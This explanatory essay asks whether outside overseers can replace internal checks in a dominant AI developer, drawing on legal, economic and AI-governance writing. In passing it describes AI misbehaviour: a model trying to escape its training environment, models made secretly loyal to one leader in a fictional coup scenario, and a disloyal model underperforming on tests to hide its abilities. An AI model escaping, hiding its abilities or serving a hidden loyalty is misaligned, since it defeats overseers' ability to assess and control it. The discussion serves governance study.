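# Can outside oversight replace internal checks in a dominant AI developer?

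## What it means to check a unified AI developer from outside

External accountability is an AI developer's duty to explain its conduct to an outside body that can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. This body, the overseer, may be a regulator, an inspector, a court or an outside board. Developers also have internal checks, such as safety teams, auditors and employees who object. Some people want the leading developer to do without most of its internal checks so that it can act under one chain of command, and would rely on overseers to hold it accountable. Whether overseers can replace those checks matters most for a dominant AI actor, meaning a private or public developer so far ahead that no rival can match or restrain it.

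No AI developer seems to be dominant in late 2026. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes the best models as largely alike in performance, with open-source and Chinese competitors a few months behind. But it also argues that the government should turn the big American labs into national labs if they fail in the financial markets. Fortune (2026) covered proposals in Washington that June for public stakes in the labs, and quoted Alex Karp, head of the data company Palantir, warning his peers that the momentum was with people who want to nationalize them. A merged, state-backed lab could be dominant in a way that no current lab is.

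### Why anyone wants one voice

Under unified command, one person or small group can decide for the whole organization and nobody inside can block the decision. Internal pluralism means that several parts of the organization can each find faults, argue, refuse or warn without the leader's permission.

In the classic defence of unified command, *The Federalist 70*, Hamilton (1788) wanted a single American president because "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" come more readily from one man than from several. He also argued that one man is easier to hold to account. When several people share power, each can blame the others and the public cannot work out whom to punish, whereas one man alone is "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected". On this view, giving up internal checks strengthens the outside one. But Hamilton was relying on elections, a large legislature, and an executive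 whose acts come to light sooner or later, whereas a training run in a guarded data centre may never come to light.

The best-known AI version is *IV. The Project*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that predicted a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected a year in which the situation would change every week. As an example, he described having to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months when tests of whether a system is under control look ambiguous and, according to intelligence reports, China has stolen the model's weights (the trained numbers that amount to a copy of it). He thought regulation was too slow for this, private companies were too insecure to withstand Chinese espionage, and competing labs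 were too tempted to skip safety work, since no lab would want to give up its lead alone.

Yet his "sane chain of command" includes courts, laws, a constitution, and generals who refuse illegal orders, the last of which is an internal check. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also supports a national project and raises concerns about speed, likewise calls for mechanisms that stop any single person or group from using the technology unchecked.

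Arguments for merging AI labs into one project do not by themselves justify silencing the people inside those labs, because a single project need not have a single commander. A single national project can have divisions that disagree and hold real vetoes, and five competing companies can each be run autocratically.

### What critics inside an organization do

Internal critics notice errors, argue against plans, refuse to carry them out, and warn outsiders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) collects working examples of each from other fields.

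The technical staff who work directly with a model will usually be the first to notice that something is wrong with it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives employees a way to argue by letting them file a "differing professional opinion", which goes to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's own chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels like this, which have to resolve the dispute, from those that only pass the complaint upwards and let leaders ignore it. At Toyota, anyone on the production line can refuse to continue by pulling a cable that stops it. Warning outsiders depends on legal protection, and the law is poorly suited to AI. US contractors are protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but experts disagree so widely about AI risk that a whistleblower may struggle to show that a danger is substantial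 or specific.

Outsiders can do some of the work of internal checks. An inspector with good access can notice errors, and a board can argue against decisions. Replacing employees' ability to refuse is much harder, because outsiders have no labour to withhold. A court may forbid a training run, but someone at the developer still has to stop it.

### Accountability, transparency and control

The definition at the start follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which examines how to establish whether European institutions are accountable. It describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", in three stages. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct. The forum can then question the actor and dispute the account. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Consequences need only be possible, and they can include fines, criminal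 penalties, a veto over a decision, or public disgrace. Someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an audit office finds waste and parliament penalises the minister.

This narrow definition excludes much of what AI companies do. A developer that posts a safety report on its website has been transparent, but no particular body has to read the report, and none can demand a better one. Consultation before a decision does not count either, since nobody judges the result.

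Accountability also differs from control, which for Bovens means having power over someone and includes giving direct orders. Accountability mostly works after the fact. Officials do adjust their behaviour when they expect questions later, but this offers little protection if the first serious mistake is irreversible. Proposals for AI therefore tend to give the overseer stopping power, the authority to forbid or halt an action but not to order a different one. Directing power goes further and includes the authority to tell the developer what to build, for whom, or how to use it.

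Bovens also gives Hamilton's complaint a modern name, "the problem of many hands." Outsiders often cannot tell who contributed what to an organization's conduct. Unified command solves this problem because the overseer knows exactly whom to blame, but the overseer may still not know what happened.

### Four kinds of overseer

The table's examples come from the United States, where most proposals for a single AI project originate. The speeds are rough estimates.

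| Overseer | Where it gets information | How fast it can act | What it can impose | Who appoints it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | Licence applications, compulsory reports, its own inspections | Before the fact where an operator needs a licence; slowly when it must write new rules | Binding rules, refusal of a licence, fines | The president nominates five commissioners; the Senate confirms them |
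| Inspector (an agency's inspector general) | Agency records, subpoenas, whistleblowers | Mostly after the fact; reports to Congress twice a year | Findings and recommendations, which others must enforce | The president with Senate consent at large agencies; the agency's head at many small ones |
| Court (federal) | Whatever the parties file or the judge orders them to produce | Only once someone brings a case; often years to a judgment, though an emergency order can take days | Injunctions, damages, criminal penalties | The president nominates judges; the Senate confirms them |
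| Outside board (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board) | A legal right of access to nuclear weapons facilities | While the work is going on | Recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but may reject | The president nominates up to five experts, no more than three from one party; the Senate confirms them |

The categories overlap. An inspector general has an office inside the agency it inspects, and counts as an outside check mainly because it also reports to Congress. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. In his account, most inspectorates and audit offices have few powers of enforcement and get their influence from the minister or parliament they report to. Publication matters for the same reason. The Pentagon's inspector general reports become public within 60 days, except for anything that might endanger national security. If the developer can remove material from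 an overseer's published findings, it has a redaction right, and the public sees only what the developer leaves in.

As the last column shows, the president does most of the appointing in every row. That is tolerable when the developer is a private company. But if the developer is a government project with the president at the top of its chain of command, the same person picks most of the overseers and runs the project they oversee. The remaining checks are the Senate, fixed terms and the rule about parties.

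### Information, speed, relocation

An overseer can fail by knowing too little, acting too late, or ending up with the power it set out to restrain, and outside oversight can be tested for each of these failures.

The main measure of how well informed an overseer is is the information gap, the difference between what the developer knows about its systems and conduct and what the overseer knows. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a lab having a new capability and the public hearing of it. He expects leaders to lengthen that delay once the systems become powerful enough to frighten people. He expects that a few dozen people would then judge whether the systems were safe, and that the White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might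 leak. A president who already knew the secret might hear a whistleblower and think "Traitor!" This forecast is untested, but it is plausible that secrecy meant to keep out spies would also keep out overseers. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, are one attempt to narrow the gap, and Anthropic has tried them.

The CRITIC system, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president, is a useful benchmark for speed. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year, and present-day drills aim for less than ten minutes. These times cover only delivery, and someone must then understand the message and decide what to do. Still, by comparison, a twice-yearly report to Congress seems unsuited to urgent warnings.

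The relocation objection is the claim that an overseer strong enough to control a dominant actor becomes the dominant actor itself. The objection can be built from an argument in *AGI and World Government* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought considers a private company the developer least likely to become a de facto world government, because the company's own state can monitor it and, if necessary, seize it by force. A government's own project has no separate state above it that could do this, so a private lab loses its strongest outside check when the government seizes it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for balancing power between institutions in the age of AI, calls for independent oversight bodies with subpoena power but warns that too much centralization creates "brittle single points of failure".

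Weak overseers have the opposite problem of capture, in which they gradually come to serve those they oversee or those who appoint them. Giving an overseer only the power to stop actions helps with both problems but does not fully solve them, because an overseer who can keep refusing can bargain over what they will finally accept.

### One project, and nobody to compare it with

These worries became pressing when people began to propose merging the Western labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argued that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but that its effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down later, or China might respond by centralizing too. The effect on security was also unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend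 and more money to defend them with, but would be a much more tempting target. The clearest effect was that a merger would concentrate power. Forethought was very uncertain about the overall balance, but guessed that a merger would probably be net bad because of this concentration.

A single project could have checks by design, such as public reporting, limits on political lobbying, or licences for many companies to adapt and sell its models. Forethought argues that competitors restrain each other because their survival depends on it, whereas designed checks are policies, which are easier to reverse. Once the project had huge amounts of power, it might ignore these checks, and Forethought found no plan for preventing this that seemed nearly robust enough.

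A later Forethought paper, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes building checks into the hardware. It tentatively favours a coalition of democracies with at least a short monopoly on AGI, partly because even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Every founding member's leadership would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could use the weights. These checks would be harder to repeal than a policy, but the paper proposes splitting the weights only if the technique is feasible.

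Dominance also makes the overseer's job harder by removing rival labs, which have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's faults. A regulator with several companies in view can learn from the differences between them. If one lab spends two weeks testing a model and the others spend two months, even an official who could not run the tests has reason to ask why. A regulator overseeing only one developer has no such baseline. Forethought adds that having fewer independent experts would make it easier to install secret loyalties (hidden dispositions in a model to serve one person) undetected, which is one route to an AI-enabled coup.

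An outside overseer may also depend on the developer for its income. An evaluation firm that angers one of five developers can still work for the other four, but if it angers the only developer, it may have no customers and its staff have nowhere else to take their skills. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a national project might draft many or even most of the existing labs' employees, which would leave few independent specialists to judge it. General AI expertise is a poor substitute for specialist knowledge. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk.

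### A design that keeps both kinds of check

The same paper shows what a mixed arrangement might look like. It assumes that the US government has already centralized AGI development and takes no position on whether it should have done so.

Suppose a junior engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment. To halt training, the engineer has to go through only one person, a designated point of contact whom the project keeps away from the model so that it cannot manipulate them. Training stops, and a written justification might go to the internal compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat is credible, the board and a senior executive-branch official might be told within several more hours. The board decides whether to resume training if the matter isn't settled at a lower level. A dissenter who wants to stay anonymous can speak through a surrogate. The president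 can also order a halt.

The technical teams must also present a safety case to the board at four points: before training a large model, after the first phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. A supermajority of the board must approve it. The board would get its authority from an act of Congress and would have the same access to data centres, information and people as on-site contractors.

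Judged by the three tests, the design does well on information because the outside board hears from critics inside the company, namely the technical staff, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team. Without them, the board would have to rely far more on safety cases written by people who want approval. On speed, a response within hours is respectable, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can rule out a loss of control within minutes. Letting any engineer trigger a pause also creates a risk of sabotage, which is why pauses longer than an hour would need senior approval.

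The paper has least to offer on relocation. Its board could halt a model but could not decide strategy, such as how to negotiate with China afterwards. The paper acknowledges that decisions about halting and strategy cannot be cleanly separated, since fear of falling behind may affect anyone's sense of acceptable risk, and it leaves the wider danger of concentrated power out of its scope. It also accepts that convincing safety cases for much stronger models are not yet possible, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's picture of a race in which months decide the outcome is likely to object to the board because of that pause.

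## Arguments about whether outside checks can replace inside ones

American lawyers have argued over a similar question for about two decades. The US president commands an enormous organization, can act in secret, and moves faster than Congress or the courts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President Bush created military tribunals, detained suspected terrorists and expanded electronic surveillance, often without asking Congress first. Legal scholars then disagreed about what, if anything, had restrained the presidency. Some credited outsiders, while others thought the outsiders had failed and wanted stronger checks inside the executive branch.

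### Many people watching one president

In a Lawfare post announcing his 2012 book *Power and Constraint*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith argues that checks and balances "deeply constrain the national security presidency". He credits Congress and the courts, which pushed back unusually hard for wartime, and many newer watchers, including reporters, human rights groups, government lawyers and inspectors general. He calls this arrangement a "synopticon", in which many people watch one, and thinks it works partly because officials take more care when they know others are watching.

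The record gives Goldsmith some support. Bush set up the Guantanamo tribunals by unilateral order. By the time Obama took office in January 2009, Congress had legislated on the tribunals and the treatment of detainees, and the Supreme Court had repeatedly ruled against the government. Obama kept most of the policies that had survived, which Goldsmith attributes to this vetting. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review of his *Power and Constraint* (2012), everyone Goldsmith interviewed, from officials to activists, believed they were on the losing side, and he described the result as "a harmonious system of mutual frustration". This evidence is weaker, because one side can be winning even when all of them believe they are losing.

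Katyal (2013), in *Stochastic Constraint*, agreed that these outsiders constrain presidents but doubted that they could replace the older checks. His argument starts from the Coase theorem in economics, which holds that if bargaining has no transaction costs, people reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Then it would not matter whether Congress set policy and the president objected, or the president acted and Congress objected. But objecting is hard. Congress may need years to learn of a secret programme, and by then the agencies have organized their work around it, so a president who moves first keeps much of what he took.

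Katyal contrasts Bush with two presidents who also acted first. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) in 1861, and Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, but both asked Congress to judge what they had done. An AI developer could copy them by disclosing a risky training run as soon as it starts, but that would help only if its leader wanted scrutiny. Moving first may also give a developer a larger advantage than it gives a president, since a legislature can repeal a detention policy but cannot recall every copy of a stolen or released model.

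Katyal's other main objection is that journalists and activists receive no intelligence briefings and mostly learn what officials tell them or leak. He therefore calls these outsiders a "third-best" option, behind a legislature that checks the executive and officials who check each other. This is a serious problem for replacing internal checks with outside oversight, because removing internal critics also removes the people most likely to inform the outsiders. Several of Goldsmith's watchers, including the lawyers and inspectors general, work inside the executive branch, and he presents the newer watchers as an addition to Congress and the courts, so he isn't proposing such a replacement.

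A private AI developer faces some of the same watchers. Reporters cover it, and it cannot count on the deference that judges often show a president in foreign affairs. But the federal laws on freedom of information and inspectors general apply to government agencies, not companies. Leaks would come mainly from employees, whom the company can dismiss.

### Voters and public opinion

According to the review *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's book *The Executive Unbound* (2010) claims that law, Congress and the courts do not meaningfully constrain the president in practice. Posner and Vermeule think politics does.

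Vermeule (2011), in *The Constitution in 2020*, explained the idea with a comparison from the historian Macaulay. The Roman emperors kept up the appearance of a republic but ruled through a standing army. The Tudor monarchs of England faced weak legal limits, but they knew the nation would rise against them if they pushed it too far. Vermeule thinks a modern president has some of the emperors' power and some of the Tudors' fear of the public, and must also win elections. Congress cannot keep up with events and gives presidents broad powers. But presidents follow opinion polls closely, and a large class of wealthy, educated people has the time to scrutinize them and to fund civil liberties groups. Vermeule also cites a finding by Adam Przeworski and colleagues that no democracy had become authoritarian once average income passed about $6,000 in 1995 dollars.

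If this is right, it supports unified command, because a leader could do without internal vetoes as long as the public could still remove the leader. However, Posner and Vermeule make a fairly modest claim. In a passage quoted by Law & Liberty, they expect politics and public opinion to "at least block the most lurid forms of executive abuse". A developer could make a catastrophic technical mistake without doing anything the public would recognize as lurid.

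The Mises Institute's review of *The Executive Unbound* argues that voters may be able to detect a leader who only pretends to serve the public, but that a sincere leader with badly mistaken beliefs would pass any test of sincerity. The head of an AI lab who honestly believes that only their lab can be trusted with the technology would pass too. Katyal adds that second-term presidents do not face re-election and that popular presidents meet less resistance.

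A private developer has no voters. Shareholders may be able to replace its chief executive, but they mostly want profits. Customers can leave only if they have a good alternative, and they may not have one if the developer is dominant. The public can still press politicians to act against the company, so Posner and Vermeule's argument amounts to an argument for relying on the government. If the government runs the project, voters have power over whoever heads it, but only at election time and only if they know what the project is doing.

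AI may also weaken the natural checks that Vermeule describes. The Tudors feared their subjects because they could not rule without them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all three. Strikes would then do much less damage. Przeworski's income threshold is weak evidence about a ruler with such AI, because it comes from a period when no ruler could replace people this way.

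### Inside checks as the substitute

Inside checks can also substitute for outside ones. In *Internal Separation of Powers*, Katyal (2006) asked what officials inside the executive branch could do when an outside check had failed. He called a legislature that checks the executive "first-best" and divisions within the executive "second-best".

In his account, Congress lost much of its control over the executive branch in 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress cancel agency actions without the president's agreement. Since then, Congress has usually had to pass a new law to do so, and the president can veto it. A president can read a vague statute broadly, rely on the courts to defer to that reading, and then threaten to veto any correction. Senator John McCain could have persuaded all ninety-nine of his colleagues to overrule Bush and still have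 lost without a two-thirds majority in the House. Party loyalty weakens congressional control further, since legislators seldom want to restrain a president from their own party.

Katyal's remedies include better job protection for career officials and agencies with overlapping duties, so that the State and Defense Departments have to persuade each other. He particularly admires the State Department's Dissent Channel, through which any officer can disagree with an ambassador or senior official. In most cases the department must acknowledge the message within two days and give a substantive reply within two months. William Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, set it up in 1971 because he thought he wasn't hearing contrary views, which suggests that leaders themselves have reason to want internal critics. Katyal also cites a comparison of two presidents. Franklin Roosevelt gave officials overlapping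 assignments and often knew more than they did, while Eisenhower had tidier reporting lines and tended to be the last in his office to learn the details. Two presidents are a small sample, but the comparison counts against the idea that a leader with final authority must get information through a single channel.

Katyal's shorter *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) proposes a Director of Adjudication to resolve legal disagreements between agencies. The director would take over this job from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose position is awkward because it also advises the president. The president could overrule the director. Katyal allows presidential overrides throughout because he thinks speed matters in a crisis, but he relies on reports to Congress to make overrides politically risky.

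Katyal's own evidence shows how such checks can fail. When the White House planned the military tribunals, officials kept the final details from the national security adviser and the secretary of state. The government had the overlapping departments that Katyal wanted, but the people around the president decided whom to consult. An AI developer could likewise have two safety teams and a dissent channel, and its chief executive could still keep a training run secret from all of them.

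A private developer can copy Katyal's overlapping teams fairly easily, but it lacks civil-service protections and has no legislature that receives regular reports and can punish the leader for ignoring them. Katyal's internal checks depend on outsiders to impose consequences, and Goldsmith's outsiders depend on insiders for information, so either kind of check is a poor replacement for the other.

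### The relocation objection in steps

Suppose an overseer did have good information and could act in time. The relocation objection would still apply, and its steps are as follows:

1. An overseer controls a dominant developer only if it can make the developer comply against its leaders' wishes.
2. To do this, the overseer needs more power than the developer has.
3. An overseer with more power than a dominant developer is itself a dominant actor.
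4. A dominant actor is dangerous unless someone else controls it.
5. Premises 1 to 3 also apply to anyone who controls the overseer.

The conclusion is that adding overseers still leaves a dangerous dominant actor. It is the overseer at the top or, if control fails lower down, whichever actor that failure leaves unchecked.

Premise 2 is doubtful in ordinary life. A judge has no army and far less money than a large company, but can still block its actions because police, banks and the company's own staff obey court orders. The premise becomes more plausible as a developer automates its work. If AI systems loyal to the chief executive do most of the work, fewer employees can carry out the judge's order, and the overseer may need force or powerful AI of its own. Physical bottlenecks would still help the overseer for a while, since a data centre needs electricity regardless of its staff's loyalties.

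### Stopping power can turn into directing power

One reply is that premise 3 is false. An overseer that can only stop the developer from doing things could do harm by blocking useful work. But it could not make the developer build a weapon, spy on an opponent or hand over its best model, so it could not use the developer's systems to take over a country. This seems a good reason to prefer an overseer with only the power to stop things wherever that power is enough.

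The presidential veto shows how the advantage can disappear. A veto can only block legislation, but Katyal argues that it now entrenches presidential decrees, because a president can issue a decree and then veto Congress's attempt to reverse it. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it answered to a government with its own AI project. It could halt private competitors while the government's project continued, which would help determine who ended up with the strongest systems.

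Even an overseer with no project of its own can steer a developer's work by refusing selectively. If it rejects nine designs and approves the tenth, it has in effect chosen the design. Lawmakers could limit this by listing the permitted grounds for a halt, or by making each halt expire unless a second body renews it. However, a stubborn developer can wait out a halt that expires. If hospitals or armed forces have come to depend on a developer's systems, the threat of a shutdown gives the overseer nearly as much leverage as the right to give orders.

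### Splitting the overseer's powers

Another reply is to divide oversight among several bodies. An inspector could have access to the developer's systems but no power to halt them, while a court could order a halt but would see only the evidence brought by the inspector or others. Together they might be able to control the developer, though neither could easily take it over. This also undermines premise 3, because no single actor would have the power to control the developer.

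How well multiple overseers work depends on whether any one of them can order a halt alone. Suppose each of three overseers has an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If any one can order a halt, the system gets past all three less than 1% of the time. If all three must agree, they halt it only about half the time. Suppose each overseer also has an independent 5% chance of abusing the power to halt. The chance of at least one abusive halt is about 14% if any one can act alone, and negligible if all three must agree. Letting each overseer act alone therefore protects against negligence, while requiring agreement protects against abuse, so a designer has to decide which is the greater danger.

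Splitting powers also takes time and brings back Hamilton's problem of shared blame. An inspector can blame the court for not acting, and the court can blame the inspector for weak evidence.

### Guards who watch each other

If there are several overseers, perhaps they can also check each other. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) discussed a problem raised by the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that husbands could trust the guards they set over their wives. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, and Hurwicz noted that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

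Hurwicz first explains why good rules need enforcement. Economists often look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Such an arrangement can still need enforcing, because the calculation usually covers only the moves that the rules allow. Hurwicz distinguishes this legal game from the "true game", in which people can also lie, take bribes or ignore the rules. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. By this standard, a charter that requires a developer to obey its outside board gives little assurance that the developer will do so until someone works out what it would lose by disobeying.

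Hurwicz offers several ways to end the chain of guards. One relies on people he calls "intervenors", whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough influence to restrain others. He thinks such people exist but are rare. Voters can also act as the final guards by removing elected supervisors who tolerate corrupt officials. Sometimes a physical device can replace a guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. The kill switches in Forethought's proposal for an international project are only a partial AI equivalent, because someone still has to decide when to use them.

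Hurwicz's most relevant suggestion is a circle of three guards. The first protects the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Nobody is at the top, so the chain needs no fourth guard. This directly answers premise 5, under which each new controller must be more powerful than the last. But Hurwicz says the circle succeeds if watching produces truthful behaviour, which is most of what an AI overseer would need to prove. A guard can watch closely and still not understand what is going on, and all three can agree to share the treasure, a possibility examined in formal models of collusion.

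Another of his examples suggests what might prevent such a deal. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials broke the arrangement with a sting operation. They were not elected and may not have been especially virtuous, but the prosecutions advanced their careers, a reward that came from outside the chain of bribes. An AI inspector whose next job will probably be at the developer, or at the regulator that wants the developer to succeed, has much less to gain by exposing such a deal.

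### When one person appoints all the overseers

All these replies assume that the overseers are at least somewhat independent of each other. If one person appoints all three, they may behave like one overseer. If they all overlook whatever that person wants overlooked, the chance of missing a dangerous system in the calculation above goes from under 1% back up to 20%, or higher if that person wants the system built. Katyal similarly argues that a strong president can block two executive branch agencies with little more effort than one.

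Still, a shared appointer doesn't always ruin a check. When Katyal wrote in 2006, Republican presidents had appointed seven of the nine Supreme Court justices, yet the court had rejected several of the Bush administration's main legal claims about detainees. The Office of Legal Counsel, also run by the president's appointees, had endorsed those claims. Supreme Court justices serve for life and don't have the president as a client, whereas the office's lawyers regularly attended White House meetings and advised the president they were supposed to restrain. The comparison is rough, partly because more than one president had chosen the justices. But it suggests that an appointer's power over overseers after appointing them matters at least as much as the appointment itself. Despite its independence, the court didn't rule on the military tribunals until 2006, almost five years after Bush's order.

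Katyal also suggests that when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, the minority party could appoint two ombudsmen to each agency to receive complaints from whistleblowers and report to Congress. This would work only where a rival party exists and has legal rights that the majority respects. A company has no opposition party, so someone whom the chief executive cannot dismiss would have to choose at least some of its overseers. Those overseers would also need secure terms and their own budget.

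### Both sides can claim to be preventing a coup

Who appoints the overseers matters more if the appointer might want to seize power. Forethought names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They could use AI workers that obey only them, systems with secret loyalties, or exclusive access to powerful capabilities such as hacking and weapons design. So a government overseer cannot be treated as a neutral party between a dangerous company and the public.

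In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a takeover begins as an attempt to prevent misuse. Nathan Reeves, who runs a US government AI project, fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. On the advice of an AI system that only he can use, he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. Outside testers cannot find the hidden loyalty because his project is far ahead of everyone else's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

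The roles could be reversed. A president could announce, perhaps correctly, that the head of a leading lab was becoming dangerously powerful, and appoint trusted allies to supervise the lab. The allies would gain access to its models and a say over who could use them. This would look like oversight to the public, and for a time it might be. The danger would be greatest if the president could dismiss the supervisors at will, or if they could use the models for the president's purposes as well as inspect them.

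Forethought recommends spreading power among several institutions. It wants both the executive and the legislature to build technical expertise, governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and rules to stop any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, though it expects some to be hard for one person to undo. These measures seem much safer than leaving prevention entirely to the president's appointees, but they work best if governments adopt them before any developer becomes dominant.

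Outside auditors with weaker AI than the developer may also be unable to detect secret loyalties in its models, and a disloyal model might deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities. Auditors with equally strong AI would have a better chance, but they would then have some of the capabilities that make a coup possible. Forethought favours sharing capabilities with several independent groups so that they can keep each other in check. This is Hurwicz's circle again, and it works only if the groups would rather expose each other than cooperate.

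We cannot tell from argument alone how many employees would warn an outsider after their own leader had stopped listening, or how long an overseer would take to act on the warning. Goldsmith and Katyal both looked at the US presidency in the decade after September 11 and agreed that outsiders eventually constrained it, but Katyal worried much more about the harm a president could do in the meantime. How long outsiders take matters a good deal with an AI developer that might do irreversible damage within weeks.

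## Models of an overseer's information, speed and loyalty

Economists and political scientists have modeled most of the ways an overseer can fail. Their models are deliberately simple, and most are about firms and government agencies in general, but they show what must be true for outside oversight to work.

### When silence counts as bad news

An overseer might hope that a developer will volunteer what it knows because keeping quiet would look worse. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out when this hope is justified. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of evidence about a product and wants to sell as much as possible. He can withhold evidence but cannot lie, and the buyer knows this. Milgrom mentions that the same game applies to a regulated firm and its regulator.

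Suppose a developer gets a score between 0 and 100 on a safety test and can publish it or stay silent. If every developer stayed silent, the overseer would assume an average score of 50, so any developer scoring above 50 would do better to publish. Silence would then suggest a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so developers scoring above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

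In Milgrom's proof, let θ be the product's quality, x the evidence and r(x) the salesman's report. The salesman never sends a report that makes the product look worse than the full evidence would, so E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the two sides of the inequality have the same average. Since the right side is never below the left, the two must be equal. The buyer therefore learns everything relevant to the purchase.

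This depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An AI developer may have an innocent reason for silence, because it has not run the test or because the details might help hackers. Suppose that one developer in four has such a reason, whatever its score, and that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The overseer's best guess about a silent developer then settles at 33, and every developer with a lower score stays silent. If a share q of developers has an innocent reason, the cut-off is √q/(1 + √q) of the way up the scale. Even if only one developer in a hundred has an innocent reason, developers with the worst 9% of scores, which an overseer most needs to see, can still hide them.

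Letting the developer redact text causes the same problem, since readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a trade secret or a failed test. Letting an overseer read the full version in private solves the problem for the overseer but not for the public. Another remedy is to make the developer register each test before running it, so that a missing result is noticeable. But the developer might then avoid tests it expects to fail. The salesman in Milgrom's model cannot avoid gathering unfavorable evidence in this way, because he starts with a fixed amount of evidence.

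A developer can also keep evidence from an overseer by flooding it with information. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of evidence, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the k most favourable. The buyer knows this and allows for it, but never sees the rest. An overseer with time to read only 20 of 1,000 test results should therefore choose the 20 itself.

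Finally, Milgrom's buyer can respond to silence by buying less. A government that depends on a dominant developer's systems may assume the worst about a missing result but keep using the systems, in which case the developer loses little by withholding it.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

An overseer with the legal right to forbid a training run may still have little control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss has formal authority over a subordinate who proposes projects, and each may or may not learn what the projects would do. If the boss learns, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns, she approves his proposal because she might pick something worse on her own, so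 he has real authority without formal authority.

With the overseer as the boss and the developer as the subordinate, the overseer's expected payoff is

u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

Here B is what the overseer's favourite project is worth to it, E is the chance that the overseer is informed, and e is the chance that the developer is. The congruence parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of B the overseer can expect when the developer gets its way. The last term, g(E), is the cost of becoming informed. The overseer has the final word in every case, but if E is 10% and e is 90%, it makes the real decision 10% of the time and the developer makes it 81% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

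The model assumes that approving an unexamined project is better, on average, than doing nothing. That is reasonable for a division of General Motors but questionable for an AI system that might cause a catastrophe. An overseer who expects harm from an unexamined system should refuse it. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case in a footnote, where one of the projects would definitely hurt the boss and she can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A safety case is supposed to provide this kind of evidence, but it works only if the overseer can check the evidence.

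Giving the overseer more formal authority may also leave it with less information. Before the investigation starts, the subordinate can share information that would make the boss's job easier. Let β be the share of his best payoff that he can expect when she gets her way. He gains from helping her only if β is greater than e, his own chance of being informed. A developer that understands its systems well and expects to dislike the overseer's decisions will therefore keep quiet. In the basic model, a subordinate whom the boss cannot overrule always benefits when she is better informed, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in more realistic versions. An overseer that can overrule a developer therefore especially needs informants who do not share the leader's interests.

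Overloaded bosses lose real authority because they have less time for each project, and bosses who get involved late lose it too. Aghion and Tirole point out that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the document arrives usually have to accept it. An overseer who first hears of a model when the finished safety case arrives is in much the same position.

Adding overseers has mixed effects. If several share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate and may leave it to the others. If their aims differ, the developer may be able to play them off against each other. But disagreement can also give each overseer a reason to investigate for itself, and makes it more likely that one will use a veto.

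### Patrols and alarms

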